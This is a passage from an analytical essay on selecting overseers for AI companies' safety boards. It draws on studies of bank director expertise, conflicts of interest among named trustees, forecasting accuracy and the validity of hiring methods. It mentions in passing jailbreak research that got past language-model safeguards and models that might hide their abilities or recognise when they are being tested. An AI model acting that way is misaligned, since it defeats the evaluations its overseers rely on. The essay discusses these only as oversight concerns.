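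| Study | Banks | Measure of expertise | Result for boards with more expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hau and Thum | 29 largest German banks, 25 of them in the analysis of losses | Average score on six kinds of financial experience | Losses about 46% lower in relation to assets |
| Minton and colleagues | Between 193 and 322 US banks and savings institutions a year, each with over $1 billion in assets | Share of independent directors with a background in finance | Share returns about 5 percentage points worse in 2007–2008 |
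| Fernandes and Fich | 398 US banks | Average number of years that outside directors had spent in the financial sector | Share returns about 4 percentage points better in 2007–2008 |

Hau and Thum gathered the biographies of 593 board members and scored each on 14 yes-or-no criteria. Six concerned financial experience, such as whether the person had ever worked in a bank or in US financial markets. The others covered education and management, such as whether the person had a degree in economics or a career in management. Only financial experience had a statistically significant link to losses. The 46% figure is somewhat too high because it is a difference in logarithms read as a percentage. An exact conversion of their estimate gives about 37%.

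Much of the German result comes from the difference between private and state-owned banks. At private banks, 20.9% of the directors who represented the owners had experience of US financial markets, compared with 2.6% at state-owned banks, where politicians and officials held many of the seats. The state-owned banks lost at least twice as much as the private banks, relative to their size.

Fernandes and Fich also found that about 1% of the banks with more experienced outside directors failed outright, compared with 4.7% of those with less experienced ones. They found no link between experience and share returns in the years before the crisis.

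### Why the studies disagree

Both American studies measured US banks' share returns over the same two years, but they reached opposite results, partly because they defined expertise differently. Minton and colleagues counted finance professors, accountants and the finance chiefs of non-financial companies as experts, and only 12% of their experts were commercial bankers. Fernandes and Fich counted years of work or board service in the financial sector. A business professor who had never worked at a bank would count as an expert in the first study but add nothing to the score in the second. Minton and colleagues suggested that the results differed because the studies used different measures, banks and statistical controls.

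Fernandes and Fich later narrowed their finding in *Are outside directors with greater board tenure valuable?* (2023), which reports that financial experience helped more when directors had gained it through long service on the bank's own board than when they had gained it elsewhere. Banks with more of these long-serving directors had also taken less risk before the crisis. The directors may have learned their bank's weaknesses, but cautious, stable banks may also keep their directors longer.

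The more troubling explanation is that expertise can have two opposite effects. A director who understands a complex investment is better able to reject a bad one, but may also see that a dangerous one is attractive for shareholders, who keep the gains but can lose no more than they put in.

Suppose a bank with $5 million of shareholders' money and $95 million of borrowed money is considering an investment that is equally likely to gain or lose $20 million, so the average result is zero. If the investment succeeds, shareholders gain $20 million. If it fails, they lose their $5 million, and the lenders, or a government that has guaranteed the loans, lose the other $15 million. On average, the shareholders gain $7.5 million and the others lose the same amount. A director who understood this and cared only about shareholders would vote for the investment.

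Minton and colleagues' findings fit this account. Before the crisis, shares in banks with more financial experts were more volatile, and they did better in 2006. Among the larger banks, those with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses. Banks with more experts then did worse in the crisis. After the researchers controlled for each bank's property lending and similar exposures, the link between expertise and crisis returns disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger banks. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), concluded that powerful chief executives choosing compliant experts did not explain the results.

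But shareholders' interests cannot be the whole explanation. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German cooperative banks, which are usually owned by their customers, each with an equal vote. More financial expertise on these banks' boards also went with more risk, but not with better performance. Froneberg and colleagues blame overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on the boards. Some knowledge may therefore make people more willing to take risks but no better at judging those risks.

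If an AI company's model did more damage than the company could pay for, shareholders would lose only their investment and the public would bear the rest. Technical expertise could help an overseer find a hidden danger, but it could also help them build a persuasive case for accepting it. OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety matters helps by settling whose losses an expert must consider, but it cannot prevent the expert from being overconfident.

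### What the bank studies cannot show

Directors were not assigned to banks at random. A reckless chief executive may prefer directors who won't understand the strategy, which would make ignorance appear to cause losses even if the directors made no difference. Similarly, a bank that plans complicated trades may recruit experts to help with them, which would make expertise appear to cause losses. Minton and colleagues acknowledged that banks with a strong appetite for risk might have done even worse without their experts.

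Hau and Thum tried to isolate the effect of inexperience by using state ownership and the share of politicians on each board, which a chief executive could not easily influence. This works only if these factors affected losses only through the directors' lack of financial experience, which is doubtful. For example, state-owned banks had long been able to borrow with a public guarantee, which could have encouraged poor investments under any board. Hau and Thum reply that these banks carried less debt relative to their capital than private ones, but 25 banks are too few to separate such explanations confidently.

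All the banks in these studies went through the same crisis, so the results may reflect what was useful in that crisis and not in others, and a larger sample would not fix this. The researchers worked from biographies, so they could count a director's years in banking but not whether the director read the risk reports or asked about them. An appointer can't use studies of this kind to predict what would happen if a particular board replaced one generalist with an expert.

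Later research has not settled the matter. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) lists more than a dozen studies from Europe, the United States, Asia and Africa. Most link expertise to better performance, though several results are unclear or show the opposite. The economists concede that this is not direct evidence that expertise improves performance, but they find a causal link very plausible. However, many of the studies measured profits or share returns, and a bank can be highly profitable for years while it becomes more dangerous.

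The kind of expertise an overseer has matters. In Germany, finance experience predicted smaller losses, but general management experience did not. Jin and Mamatzakis, whose study of 20 Chinese banks is on the 2024 list, found that financial market experience was associated with better results and management experience with worse ones. Eminent people from other fields may lack the relevant expertise. In 2015, the board of Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that ran into a liquidity crisis in 2023, included the head of a pharmaceutical company and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars. Hau and colleagues quote a financial journalist who thought the board had far too little banking knowledge. Similarly, an AI expert who has spent a career on self-driving cars may not know how a language model could hide its abilities during a test.

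### Knowledge and independence

If relevant experience matters most, the best-qualified overseers will often have ties to the company. Banks have faced this problem and have mostly chosen independence. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) found that bank directors in 90 countries between 2000 and 2020 were highly independent but had little previous experience of banking. Hau and Thum gave directors credit for having worked at the bank they now oversaw, but acknowledged that this might compromise the directors' independence, which they could not measure.

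The conflict between expertise and independence is sharper in AI than in banking. A banker can learn the business at any of hundreds of banks, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and they keep much of what they learn to themselves. Most people who understand these models in detail have worked for one of the companies, advised it or taken its money. Choosing an expert from a rival company doesn't solve the problem, because he or she might gain from delaying the company's work.

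Kolter's career shows that outside work can make an overseer more independent or create conflicts of interest. In 2024 he headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI, he was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, and had earlier been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. His university post makes it easier for him to oppose OpenAI, because he would still have a career if he lost his seat. His role at Gray Swan needs more scrutiny, because AI developers are its natural customers. An appointer should ask whether OpenAI buys anything from Gray Swan, whether Kolter owns shares in it, and who would tell the committee if either changed.

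His research is a good sign of relevant skill. In 2023 his team showed that automated methods could get past the safeguards of large language models, and someone who has broken safeguards is well placed to question a company's claims about its own.

Paul Christiano has a closer tie, having led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He therefore knows firsthand how the company works and where its methods are weak. He may also find it hard to judge former colleagues, or to conclude that an approach he helped create has failed. A check of his finances would not reveal either difficulty, though it should establish whether he still holds any OpenAI shares from that time.

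Christiano has at least shown that he is willing to criticise the company in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He should be judged the same way, because making a critical statement on the first day is easier than voting to stop a release.

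Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's tie to management came later, when Anthropic hired him after he had been a trustee for about seven months. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Amodei also sits on the board, and the trust elects most of its members. Before joining the trust, Cuéllar had co-led a study that informed California's AI transparency law, which Anthropic supported, and this experience made him useful both as a trustee and as an executive.

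Even if the prospect of a job never influenced Cuéllar, other trustees now know that such a move is possible. Any who want a senior job at Anthropic have a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. Cuéllar also knows how the trust deliberates, which may benefit the executives the trust has to check.

Anthropic's trust has since tried another way around the conflict by choosing Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he advises the US government as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists, as Kahn reports. Someone with his background understands measurement error and knows how a respected theory can turn out to be wrong, and he has not made his career in the AI industry. But he will need time and help to learn how testers evaluate AI models. A trust made up entirely of such people would lack anyone who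 could tell when an expert's answer was wrong.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

Recusal, in which a member steps aside from a particular decision, works well for narrow conflicts of interest. If OpenAI were considering a contract with Gray Swan, Kolter could leave the room and the committee would lose little. Recusal works badly when the conflict covers most of the member's job. Christiano could not step aside from every question about OpenAI's alignment methods without giving up the work the Foundation chose him to do.

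Christiano's announced recusals apply to his other post, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he steps aside there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of models, including other companies'. This protects the government's tests from his tie to OpenAI, but it also means he can't help with them. It doesn't make him more independent of OpenAI when he sits on its safety committee. If his government colleagues test an OpenAI model, they also know that he may read their report as a member of that committee.

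An observer seat gives an overseer information but no vote. Christiano can hear the commercial board discuss a release and then judge it for the Foundation without having to defend an earlier vote. A company could also give such a seat to an expert whose ties are too strong for full membership. The expert would explain the evidence and leave the decision to others. This helps only if the voting members can question what they hear, because otherwise the observer makes the decision in practice without being accountable to anyone.

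Pay that does not depend on the share price removes the incentive that may have made some bank experts too willing to take risks. Anthropic's trust already excludes people with a financial stake in the company. Such a rule would reduce a committee's knowledge very little, though it may put off some candidates. It should also cover shares that former employees still own, because the company's decisions affect their value too. No pay rule can remove the influence of friendships or the hope of a later job.

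Cooling-off periods before and after someone serves have very different drawbacks. A long wait between working for a company and overseeing it weakens a person's old loyalties, but it also lets their knowledge go out of date. Hau and Thum gave directors extra credit for financial market experience gained after 1990, because older experience loses its value. Knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster. Christiano left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, and is a strong candidate only because he kept working on advanced models elsewhere.

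A ban on joining the company's management for, say, two years after leaving the trust or board would not reduce the overseers' knowledge, and it would have prevented Cuéllar's move. Some capable people in mid-career would probably refuse to serve if it closed off future jobs, but the ban would cover only the company they had overseen, and a candidate who sees the seat as a step towards a job there is a poor choice anyway. The ban should also cover consulting, because otherwise the company could offer the same reward that way.

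These measures limit ties but add no expertise, which a committee can get by hiring its own technical staff. A few full-time specialists could read the raw test results, repeat some of the tests and warn members about weaknesses that management had left out. They would also save time for members, who realistically don't have enough of it to all become experts. The committee would have to choose these staff, set their pay and control their budget, because staff who depend on management for promotion would have the same conflict as the people they were checking. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation has no visible staff for this work. That is one of the cheaper gaps to close, given what OpenAI spends on training.

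Independent staff would come from the same small pool as expert directors, and many would hope to work for an AI company later, so they should also have a cooling-off period. They could not replace expert members, because a committee that cannot judge its advisers still has to defer to others. At least one voting member needs to know enough to choose good staff and to notice when they are wrong.

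## What good judgement is, and how far it can be measured

Whoever appoints an overseer can test their technical knowledge with questions that have right answers. Judgement is harder to test, because overseers use it on questions that nobody can answer for certain at the time. If a committee approves a model and nothing goes wrong, its members may have assessed the danger well or may have been lucky.

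People also use "judgement" to mean several abilities at once. A former general may decide quickly under pressure but never admit to being unsure, while a scientist may know exactly how uncertain the evidence is but be unable to act until more arrives. An appointer who asks only whether a candidate has "good judgement" will learn little, so it helps to test each ability separately.

### The abilities that make up judgement

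A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated director calls each of 100 events 70% likely, about 70 of them happen. An appointer can measure this by asking for probabilities on many questions that will soon have answers.

Updating on evidence means changing one's mind by the right amount. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability, and 80 of these would test positive. So would 90 of the 900 without it. A positive result should therefore raise the overseer's estimate to 80 in 170, or 47%, and a negative one should lower it to 20 in 830, or about 2%. A candidate who becomes nearly certain after a positive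 result has overreacted, and one who stays near 10% has ignored the evidence. The error rates of real tests are rarely known, but a candidate should at least ask for them.

When experts disagree, an overseer has to weigh their arguments rather than simply follow the most senior or most confident expert. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts about AI from a large panel of experts. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between the experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so an overseer who hears only one expert misses much of the uncertainty. A candidate can show this skill by explaining what each side would expect to see if it were right, and which test would settle the disagreement.

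An appointer can also test whether candidates recognise the limits of their knowledge. The candidate gives a range for each of 20 unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of people a company employs, and must be 90% sure that each range contains the true figure. About 18 of the ranges should contain it. If only ten do, the candidate is badly overconfident. The appointer can also note whether the candidate ever declines to answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, observe that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist requests for opinions outside their field.

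Acting under pressure is the hardest of these abilities to assess with a written test. A person can estimate a danger correctly and still fail to vote against a chief executive who wants an answer tonight. An appointer needs some kind of exercise that shows how the candidate decides with too little time and information.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecasting record is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

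Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the probability stated for each and *o* is the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

The table scores two invented directors on five questions of a kind that an AI company's safety committee might ask.

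| Question | Outcome | Director A's probability | A's squared error | Director B's probability | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a rival release a comparable model within three months? | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Will outside testers find a serious flaw missing from management's report? | 1 | 0.40 | 0.3600 | 0.05 | 0.9025 |
| Will the new security controls be ready on time? | 0 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
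| Will the company have to report a safety incident this quarter? | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Will the release date slip by more than a month? | 1 | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.1240** | | **0.1825** |

Both directors favoured the correct answer on four questions and the wrong one on the question about outside testers. Director A has the better score because A was less confident in that wrong answer. But five questions are too few to rank two people. Without the question about outside testers, A would score 0.065 and B 0.0025, and B would look far better.

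Brier scores are least informative about rare disasters, which are what safety committees most need to foresee. Suppose one release in 100 causes serious harm. A director who says 0% every time scores 0.0100, while one who correctly says 1% every time scores 0.0099. The director who never sees any danger gets a near-perfect score because disasters are rare. A director who narrowed the danger down to two releases, and gave each of them 50%, would score 0.0050. But it would take a hundred releases to see the difference, and even then the difference would depend on a single event.

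### What forecasting research has found

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. His results, published in 2005, covered more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 experts. According to Kahneman and Klein, these highly educated and experienced experts did no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this more to the task than to the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

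Later tournaments used questions that resolved sooner, usually within months, and the results were more encouraging. The organisers scored thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate ones superforecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Forecasting skill therefore exists, and a long record of scored questions can show who has it.

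Few overseers have such a record, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has tested this. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and specialists for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had since resolved.

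Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and AI specialists had given it 8.6%. Across that result and three other benchmarks, superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Because all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, they are closer to one piece of evidence against the superforecasters than to four.

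Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. A committee can use this method if its members write down their estimates before discussing them.

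### How well AI experts have forecast AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and the experts have mostly continued to underestimate progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, though a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

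Much the same happened in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

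The same survey measured how far people changed their minds by repeating a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three quarters of respondents stayed within one point of their first answer. It's too early to say whether either group changed its forecasts enough, but the superforecasters, who had been further off on AI in the 2022 study, changed theirs more.

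Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. His comparison is informal and includes his own forecasts, most of which also underestimated progress.

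This is awkward for overseers, whose job is to doubt management. A director who dismissed the chief executive's forecasts as sales talk would have prepared worse than one who expected them to come true late. But the result concerns what AI models can do, and doesn't show that the same executives are right about whether their safeguards work, where they have different incentives. Eighteen months is also a short period, and because one trend dominated it, anyone inclined to expect fast progress would look skilled.

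The 2022 tournament gives little support for using forecasting records to decide whose view of catastrophic risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Some accurate forecasters were worried and others were not. A candidate's good record is still a reason to trust their estimate of next quarter's test results.

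### Getting forecasts from elsewhere

Overseers may not need to be excellent forecasters, because accurate forecasts are becoming easier to get. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own set of questions. In the tournament described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters still beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, but a gap that small could easily be chance. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* warns that the institute's resolved questions lean towards the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress this, but the point matters for overseers because they often need to look further ahead.

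They also need forecasts of how their decisions would change what happens. A safety committee, for example, wants to know how the chance of a serious incident would change if it delayed a release by a month. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI systems on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Those tests were about a year old, and the experts interviewed expected gradual improvement. Even a correct answer may not show cause and effect. If incidents are more common after delayed releases, the reason may be that companies delay their most dangerous models.

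Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. To use a forecast, an overseer has to choose the question, check what the forecast leaves out and decide in advance what probability would stop a release, and no forecasting tournament scores those skills.

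### When to trust an experienced person's instincts

Experienced candidates often rely on intuition, and sometimes they are right to. Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition works. The two spent several years trying to settle their differences and found that they mostly agreed.

Klein's best-known subjects were commanders of firefighting crews. He expected them to compare at least two plans, but they usually thought of only one. They recognised the kind of fire they faced, imagined carrying out the plan, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman had a very different experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training, watched them in field tests and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Results from the training school showed that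 his predictions were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. For example, burning buildings usually give signs before they collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether they read those signs correctly. An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions, because sound and faulty intuitions feel much the same. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions like these.

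AI oversight partly meets the first condition. Companies and people behave in fairly regular ways. Projects run late, staff soften bad news on its way up, and a team under pressure to launch finds reasons why a failed test does not count. Someone who has spent years on boards may sense these patterns correctly. The technology is much less regular. Todd reports that the best AI score on a difficult set of mathematics problems rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The signs a director learned to read in one generation of models may mean something else in the next, for example if a model starts to recognise that it is being tested.

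The feedback is worse. If OpenAI's SSC delays a model, nobody sees what would have happened without the delay. If it approves one and no disaster follows, the members cannot tell whether the model was safe or no capable attacker had tried to exploit it. After repeated approvals without trouble, they may conclude that they are good at spotting danger. Psychologists call an environment wicked when people learn the wrong lesson from experience in it. Kahneman and Klein's example is a doctor of the early 20th century who felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches about who would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

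Some parts of the job give useful feedback. If a member predicts that outside testers will find a particular weakness, the testers' report may show within weeks whether the prediction was right. Members who make many such predictions can become good at reading safety evidence. That would not make them good at judging whether to dismiss a chief executive, a decision most will face no more than once. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. They note that auditors can be reliable on figures such as unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud.

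An appointer should therefore ask what experience a candidate's instincts come from. If a former head of computer security handled dozens of break-ins and learned the cause of each, their instincts about the next one deserve some trust. A former minister who handled one national emergency has had little chance to learn which parts of the response worked.

### How well selection methods predict performance

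Employers have long compared the scores they give candidates with how those people later perform. The correlation between the two is called the predictive validity of the selection method, and it runs from 0 for a useless method to 1 for a perfect one. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of such studies in 1998, and employers and researchers relied on their figures for more than 20 years. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that many of those figures were too high.

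| Method | What the candidate does | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Validity exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers the same questions as every other candidate, scored against a set standard | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | Answers questions about the work | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Assessment centre | Performs several simulated tasks in front of trained assessors | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
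| Situational judgement test | Reads about a problem at work and chooses among possible responses | Not included | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | Has an open conversation | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | Nothing | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The best of these methods has a validity of 0.42. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, this means the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better performer only about 64% of the time. The figure is about 56% for an unstructured interview and about 52% for years of experience.

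The last column matters to anyone who will use a method only once, because validity varies a good deal between settings, partly because some employers design their interviews carefully and others don't. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that readers think of the structured interview's validity as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24. They also raised their estimate for assessment centres to 0.33, because ratings of managers' performance are less reliable than ratings of other workers, which hides part of the true correlation.

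### The dispute over the lower figures

The disagreement with the 1998 figures concerns a statistical correction. Employers can see how well people perform only if they hire them. If they hire only high scorers, those people's scores vary less, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the adjustment is about 67%, which would turn an observed 0.30 into 0.50.

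About four fifths of the studies, however, tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually chosen them in some other way, so their scores on the new test were hardly bunched. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the right adjustment for such studies is usually below 10%, but researchers had applied the large adjustment to all of them.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the advice not to correct studies of existing employees, and set out conditions in which bunching matters in those studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think they were rare, because the old selection method must resemble the new test very closely and the employer must have hired only a small fraction of applicants. Other critics object that the new estimates do not allow for how complex a job is. That could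 matter for overseers, since their work is complex, but it mainly affects the estimate for tests of general mental ability.

An appointer can choose selection methods before the dispute is settled. In both sets of figures, structured interviews and job knowledge tests are much more useful than open conversation, and years of experience are close to useless. The best methods sample the work itself, so the appointer needs a list of the decisions the post involves.

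### What an appointer gains from a good method

Suppose an appointer gives ten candidates structured interviews and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top score among ten will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.42, the expected gain in performance is 0.42 × 1.54 = 0.65 standard deviations. The person chosen will on average perform better than about 74% of such candidates, but has roughly a one in four chance of performing below the average of the ten.

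An open conversation would yield 0.19 × 1.54 = 0.29 standard deviations, less than half as much. The old figure for structured interviews, 0.51, would yield 0.79. With only three candidates, the top score is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a structured interview would yield 0.36. An AI company looking for an independent expert on AI testing may struggle to find even three candidates.

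Combining methods predicts performance better than using one alone. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.61 for a combination of six methods, including a structured interview, a situational judgement test and an integrity test. At that validity, the top scorer of ten candidates would, on average, perform 0.94 standard deviations better than the average candidate.

### How far these results apply to directors

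Almost all of this research concerns ordinary jobs, in which many people do similar work and a supervisor rates them. A director has no supervisor, and colleagues may give high ratings to directors who are pleasant and well prepared but a low rating to one who asks for another test a week before release. A method could therefore predict the ratings well but the quality of oversight badly. Studies of candidates for chief executive are more relevant, but they concern people who run companies rather than oversee them.

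Candidates for these boards also differ from each other less than ordinary applicants do, because nearly all have succeeded in demanding careers. If they vary half as much in whatever a structured interview measures, the interview's validity falls from 0.42 to about 0.23, and the gain from picking the best of ten falls to about 0.35 standard deviations.

Another problem is that what people can do differs from what they usually do. Candidates try their hardest for a day of interviews, but an overseer has to keep reading long risk reports for years, when nobody is watching. Sackett and colleagues treat best and usual performance as separate targets for selection and advise employers to decide which one they want. Safety committees need both, but an interview mostly shows a candidate's best effort.

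The comparison between methods probably carries over to directors better than the exact figures do. An applicant's charm predicts little about performance in other jobs, and there is no obvious reason why a director's charm over lunch should predict good oversight.

### Why a record of crises is too short

The most natural evidence of judgement is a record of good decisions in earlier crises. But even a genuinely good decision-maker needs a long record to stand out from a lucky one. Suppose a good overseer is right 70% of the time, and an appointer wants to tell that person from someone who might as well toss a coin. The appointer accepts a 5% chance of being fooled by a coin-tosser and wants an 80% chance of recognising the good overseer. The standard formula gives the number of decisions needed:

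*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 37

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% that the appointer chose. To pass, a candidate would have to be right in at least 24 of the 37 decisions. An overseer who faced one serious decision every quarter would need more than nine years to make 37. An overseer who was right 60% of the time would need about 153 decisions, or 38 years, while one who was right 90% of the time would need only about eight, or two years.

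These figures assume that each decision is independent and that everyone later agrees which ones were right. Neither is true of safety committees. Members see the same papers and influence each other's votes, so ten committee decisions provide less evidence about any one member than ten decisions that member made alone. Outsiders can't tell whether the delays the SSC has requested were necessary. People who know how a decision turned out also tend to let the outcome influence how they judge it.

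A coin toss is also too easy a comparison. If 95% of releases are safe, a member who approves everything is right 95% of the time. An appointer would need about 630 decisions to show that a more careful member, who is right 97% of the time, does better. AI companies don't release nearly enough models for that, and one of the wrong approvals might lead to a catastrophe.

Forecasting questions are useful because there can be many more of them, but even organised tournaments are noisy. In Wilson's results, the AI systems' remaining gap to the professionals fell from 1.25 points per question in spring 2026 to 0.26 in summer, and that change was still too small to rule out chance.

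### Judging the reasoning when results are too few

People who favour judging candidates on their reasoning and process can accept all of this arithmetic. They point out that some mistakes in reasoning are visible before any results are known. A candidate who puts the chance of a serious incident at 30% this year and 40% this quarter has contradicted themselves. So has one who reads the same risk report twice, a few weeks apart and under different titles, and approves it only once.

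Inconsistency of this kind makes judgements less accurate. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. Much of their advantage came from giving the same answer to the same facts. An appointer can therefore detect a major source of bad judgement by checking whether a candidate does the same, even without knowing the right answer.

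Good habits are observable too. Before a decision, an overseer can write down a probability estimate, the main reason for it and what would change it. A reader can then check whether the overseer asked how often similar safety arguments had failed, and whether new evidence moved the estimate in the right direction. Klein's premortem tests the same habits in a group. Before approving a plan, the group's members imagine that the plan has already failed badly and spend two minutes writing down why. The appointer learns something useful if a member can't think of any reasons or only names ones that management has already listed.

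The opposing case begins with Kahneman's confident but mistaken predictions about officer candidates. He was trained in psychology, used interviews and field tests, and watched how the candidates behaved. A board that interviews candidates about their reasoning may be just as confident with as little justification. Kahneman and Klein discuss a survey of professions in which people who select personnel were among those whose experience had not made them good at their work.

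Assessors who judge people by their explanations may also reject some who have real skill. In one study, nurses could tell that premature babies had serious infections before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how they knew. An interviewer who marked them on their reasoning would have failed them. Candidates can also learn to sound as if they reason well, for example by reading a popular book on forecasting and then talking about base rates and offering to change their mind.

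The most serious problem is that there may be no skill to measure. If nobody can predict which new model will cause a disaster, careful reasoning about that question makes guesses better written but no more accurate. These tests also don't show whether a person will vote against friends when the company's value is at stake.

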